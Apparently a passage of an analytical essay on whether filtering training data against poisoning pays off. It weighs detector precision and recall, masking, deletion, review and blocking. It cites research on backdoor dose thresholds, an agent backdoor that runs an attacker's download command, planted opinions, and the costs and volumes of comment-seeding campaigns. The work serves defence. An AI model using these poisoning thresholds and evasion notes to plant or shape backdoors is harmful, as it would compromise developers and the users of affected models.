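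The developer also doesn't know whether anyone has planted anything. If there is only a 10% chance that the 250 documents exist, the expected saving from the detector in the worked example falls from $9 million to $900,000, which still exceeds the $520,000 cost of the scan and the lost text. The scan is not worth running if the chance is below about 6%.

Xu and colleagues make a similar point about methods for removing backdoors from finished models, which they tested on image classifiers. Benchmarks measure how much accuracy a poisoned model loses under these methods, but a developer who applies one as a precaution will usually have a clean model. When the researchers ranked the methods by how much accuracy clean models lost, four pairs switched order, and the new order was correct whenever the chance of poisoning was below 24%.

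### Actions that need more precision, or less

A developer could reduce a flagged document's weight in training instead of deleting it. Compared with deletion, halving the weight loses half as much value and, if harm is proportional to weight, prevents half as much harm. The break-even precision therefore stays at one in 6 million.

Masking only the suspicious passage lowers the break-even precision. If the passage is 50 tokens of a 1,000-token page, a wrong flag removes a twentieth as much text as deleting the page. If masking also prevents all the harm, the break-even precision falls to one in 120 million. Removing less text doesn't necessarily reduce protection. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, masking medical tokens set back their largest models' learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, compared with about 30-fold for deleting whole documents.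 They were filtering a topic, though, and a planted claim may be harder to locate within a page.

Human review costs about $0.33 per flag, at one minute each and $20 an hour. The developer pays this whether or not the flag is right, so a reviewer who makes no mistakes is worth paying if the detector's precision (p) times the harm prevented by finding a seeded document (d) is more than $0.33. If finding one prevents $40,000 of harm, precision must be above about one in 120,000. The worked detector meets this requirement, with about $22,000 of review for each seeded document found.

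Even so, deletion is the better choice here. It prevents the same harm as review, but it loses only $100,000 of text, while review costs $5 million. The only advantage of review is that it rescues legitimate documents, and spending 33 cents to rescue a document worth less than one cent makes no sense. Review would be worthwhile if the flagged documents were worth more than 33 cents each, about 50 times the assumed average, or if the developer planned to do something more drastic than delete them.

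A developer who does pay for review doesn't have to review every flagged document. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes stopping when the next document is too unlikely to change the decision to justify the cost of reading it, even if relevant documents probably remain. In one task, a single relevant document settled the question, and the other 92% of relevant documents were redundant. Similarly, if reviewers only need to establish that a website belongs to a propaganda network, a few clear cases may be enough.

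Blocking a whole site requires much more precision if most of the site is innocent. Suppose a blogging platform has a million pages in the corpus, and the developer suspects that five of them contain planted comments. Blocking the platform loses about $6,700 of text whether or not the suspicion is right, and prevents $200,000 of harm if it is. The developer should therefore be at least 3.3% sure before blocking it, or 17% sure if it suspects only one comment. But if a site contains only seeded text, blocking it requires no more precision than deleting one of its documents, because the possible loss and the possible saving both grow with the number of pages.

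A source's reputation can also change how suspicious a document must look before it is blocked. The system in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* multiplies the odds that a document is poisoned by a factor ranging from 0.25 for the most trusted sources to 20 for the least trusted. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the score needed to block a document is 29% for the most trusted sources and 0.5% for the least trusted.

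When acting on a false positive does real damage, even a fairly accurate detector may not be worth running. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that flags a language model's answers when they are probably wrong, so that the model tries again. On the calibration data, retries corrected only 16.1% of the wrong answers but spoiled 76.5% of the right ones. The break-even precision, at which retries correct as many answers as they spoil, was therefore 82.6%. It rose to 85.9% on the test data, where retries corrected fewer answers.

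Publicly naming a suspected seeder requires the most precision. Assume that a false accusation costs $10 million in legal bills, compensation and lost trust, and that a correct one is worth $100,000 because it warns other developers. The developer would then need to be 99% sure before naming anyone. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tests whether a model's predictions reveal which documents it trained on. Training on a document made the model slightly better at predicting it, and the effect was clear across a large group of documents. But with a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on. If 0.2% of the documents under test had been in the training text, only 0.8% of the flags would be correct. That would be far more precision than the developer needs to delete web pages under the assumptions above, but far too little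 to accuse a person fairly.

| Action | Cost | Harm prevented or other gain | Precision required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask a 50-token passage | $0.0003 | $40,000 | 1 in 120 million |
| Delete a document | $0.007 | $40,000 | 1 in 6 million |
| Have a person check it | $0.33 | $40,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Block a million-page platform over five comments | $6,700 | $200,000 | 3.3% |
| Publicly name a seeder | $10 million | $100,000 | 99% |

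The detector in the worked example is precise enough for masking, deleting or reviewing text. Blocking a large platform or accusing anyone would require much more evidence.

### When harm depends on how many documents get through

All these figures assume that each seeded document does the same amount of harm, which is probably wrong for a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents created a backdoor but 100 did not. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, removing some of them prevents no harm unless fewer than that number remain, in which case it prevents all of it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* acknowledges that the per-document rule can't deal with a set of documents that are harmful only in combination.

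Suppose the backdoor needs 250 documents. If a seeder plants exactly 250, the detector in our worked example misses 25, too few for the attack to work. If the seeder plants 2,500, the detector catches 2,250, and one flag in 6,700 is correct instead of one in 67,000. Its precision is ten times higher, but it misses 250 documents, which is enough for the backdoor to work.

The number of documents that get through depends on recall. A seeder facing a filter has to plant more text to get the same amount past it, by a factor called the volume multiplier:

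volume multiplier = 1 / (1 − recall)

A detector with 90% recall multiplies the number of attempts a seeder needs by 10, and one with 99% recall multiplies it by 100. The next table applies these multipliers to planted comments, using survival rates measured by Graf and colleagues. About 0.13% of attempts on random pages end up in a corpus, or about 4% if the seeder posts only on pages that accept comments. The table assumes the seeder wants 250 documents to get past both the ordinary filters and the detector.

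| Detector's recall | Volume multiplier | Documents that must reach the detector | Attempts on random pages | Comments on pages that accept them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 46.9% | 1.9 | 470 | 360,000 | 12,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| 98.4% | 63 | 15,600 | 12 million | 400,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 | 19 million | 630,000 |

Li and colleagues report an average recall of 46.9% for the best rival filter and 98.4% for TraceGuard. TraceGuard's recall is about twice as high, but a seeder would have to plant 33 times as much content to get the same amount past it. Its recall varied between attacks, and the lowest was 90%. A seeder who knew which attack that was would have to plant 10 times as much as with no filter, instead of 63 times.

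### Is filtering only a constant-factor tax?

Xu and colleagues argue that filtering training text is only a "constant-factor tax" on attackers, who have to submit more documents but can still achieve the same result. If an extra document costs almost nothing, even the 25,000 needed to get past a filter with 99% recall are no obstacle on the web. Xu and colleagues think that papers on defences should report how many times more documents a filter forces an attacker to submit, and say that none of the papers they surveyed does.

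Some evidence suggests that planting can be this cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that somebody could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images, for about $60, or $0.0015 for each of 40,000 images. At the same price, 25,000 documents would cost less than $40. The Pravda propaganda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. If all of them reached the detector, it would need a recall of 99.993% to let through no more than 250.

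One reply to Xu and colleagues is that getting a document into the corpus takes more effort than putting one on the web. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need 19 million attempts on random pages to get 25,000 documents included. At one attempt per second, that would take seven months. Graf and colleagues thought automated commenting could reach up to a million pages, and even a 90% filter would raise the number of attempts needed above that.

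If each attempt cost one cent, 19 million attempts would cost $190,000. A seeder who posted only on pages that accept comments would need 630,000 comments, which would cost $6,300 and take about a week to post. The extra cost may stop a hobbyist, but probably not a government, which could easily afford either amount.

A stronger reply is that large campaigns leave patterns. Hundreds of thousands of comments pushing the same claim are easier to notice than a few thousand, and website owners have their own reasons to remove them. Graf and colleagues suggest that sites require accounts, limit how fast anyone can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Changes to WordPress alone could protect a large share of these sites. However, language models can reword every comment, and then only the timing, the accounts and the shared message would reveal the campaign.

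The argument by Xu and colleagues also relies on the filter judging each document more or less independently. Suppose a detector has 90% recall because it catches everything planted by nine seeders and nothing planted by a tenth. Planting more text wouldn't help the first nine, and the tenth would have no need to do so. A developer who finds one planted document and then removes everything similar can make a large campaign fail completely, but a seeder who finds a style the detector never flags doesn't have to plant any extra text. The volume multiplier is therefore a poor guide when the detector's errors cluster by seeder.

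Xu and colleagues don't claim that other defences work better. They drew 100,000 random text samples from a model with a working backdoor, searched them for fragments of the planted text, and found none.

### How harm grows with the dose

Whether a tenfold cut in planted text is useful depends on how harm grows with the dose, and experiments have found several patterns.

The effect of a simple backdoor rises steeply with the number of poisoned documents and then levels off. In a model with 410 million parameters, Xu and colleagues found that a backdoor worked in 56% to 79% of tests after 50 poisoned documents, depending on the training run and on how strictly they defined success. It worked every time with 250 documents, and using up to 5,000 made it no stronger. Since 50 documents often worked, 100 may not be a safe number, although this model was smaller than any that Souly and colleagues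 trained and the test was different.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a sharp threshold in the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make a hidden call to an outside tool, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor, but not how strong the learned backdoor was.

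More complex behaviour can take far more planted text. Hu and colleagues tried to use pretraining alone to put a backdoor in an agent, a model that runs commands on a computer. Their planted documents stated in ordinary prose that a trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then used clean data to train the models to follow instructions and use a command line. The table gives results with a string of rare characters as the trigger for their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

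| Planted documents | Share of training tokens | Prompts on which the agent gave the command at least once in 32 tries | Share of single tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The attack failed in all five further runs with 250 documents, which covered three model sizes and two kinds of trigger. The same number of documents was enough in the attack that made a model produce gibberish.

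These results are more encouraging than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that filters need near-perfect recall. A filter with 90% recall would have cut 500,000 planted documents to 50,000 and lowered the attack's success rate on a single try by about 99%, much more than the proportional rule predicts.

The evidence is thin because each of the lower doses was tested in only one run. At the highest dose, three runs gave success rates from 3.8% to 20%, and the table uses the most successful run. With a more natural trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", the same dose worked on 93% of prompts. The attack was also stronger in larger models. Because the command gives an attacker control of the user's machine, even a success rate of 0.07% could cause serious damage if the agent is widely used.

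Planted opinions show the opposite pattern. The next table gives the percentage-point shift toward the promoted company in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

| Share of training tokens | 65 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the larger model, the shift had almost reached its maximum at a dose of 0.01%. At the highest dose, a filter that removed 90% of the planted text would have reduced the shift only from 19.0 to 18.7 points, and one that removed 99% would have left more than half of it. In the smaller model, removing 90% would have reduced the shift by about half, and removing 99% by about five sixths. After instruction tuning, the dose made no clear difference to the larger model.

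A seeder may also want to make a model worse in general, as Poison Fountain's makers do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a known share of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ constant × (poisoned share)ᵃ

Removing 90% of the poison leaves 10% of the damage if the exponent a is 1, 1% if it is 2, and 32% if it is 0.5.

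The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. There is a simple reason to expect an exponent of 2 instead. If training has found the best possible fit to clean text, a small push away from it does little harm at first, just as a short step from the bottom of a valley hardly changes one's height.

Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Plentiful clean examples dilute the poison, but one poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones when only a few bear on the same point. In one version of the model, the power law's exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data. If real language models behave similarly, filtering would protect them least on subjects that few pages cover. The link to real models is still a hypothesis.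 The experiments also used larger shares of poison than most studies of attacks, so the power law may not hold at one document in 60 million.

### A rule that doesn't assume proportional harm

When harm isn't proportional to the number of seeded documents, the developer can compare totals directly. Screening is worthwhile if:

expected harm without it − expected harm with it > value of the text lost + cost of scanning

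Precision doesn't appear in this rule. For the worked detector and a $420,000 scan, the right side is $520,000. If a successful attack does $10 million of harm and a failed one does none, screening pays when it has at least a 5.2% chance of turning a success into a failure.

Screening changes the outcome only if a seeder plants enough text to succeed without a filter but too little to succeed despite one. If the attack needs 250 documents and recall is 90%, the seeder must plant at least 250 documents and fewer than about 2,500. With 99% recall, the upper limit rises to 25,000. If the developer had to accept a 1% false positive rate to reach that recall, the lost text would cost $1 million instead of $100,000, and the chance of changing the outcome needed to justify screening would rise to about 14%. The extra recall would be worthwhile only if seeders were fairly likely to plant between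 2,500 and 25,000 documents.
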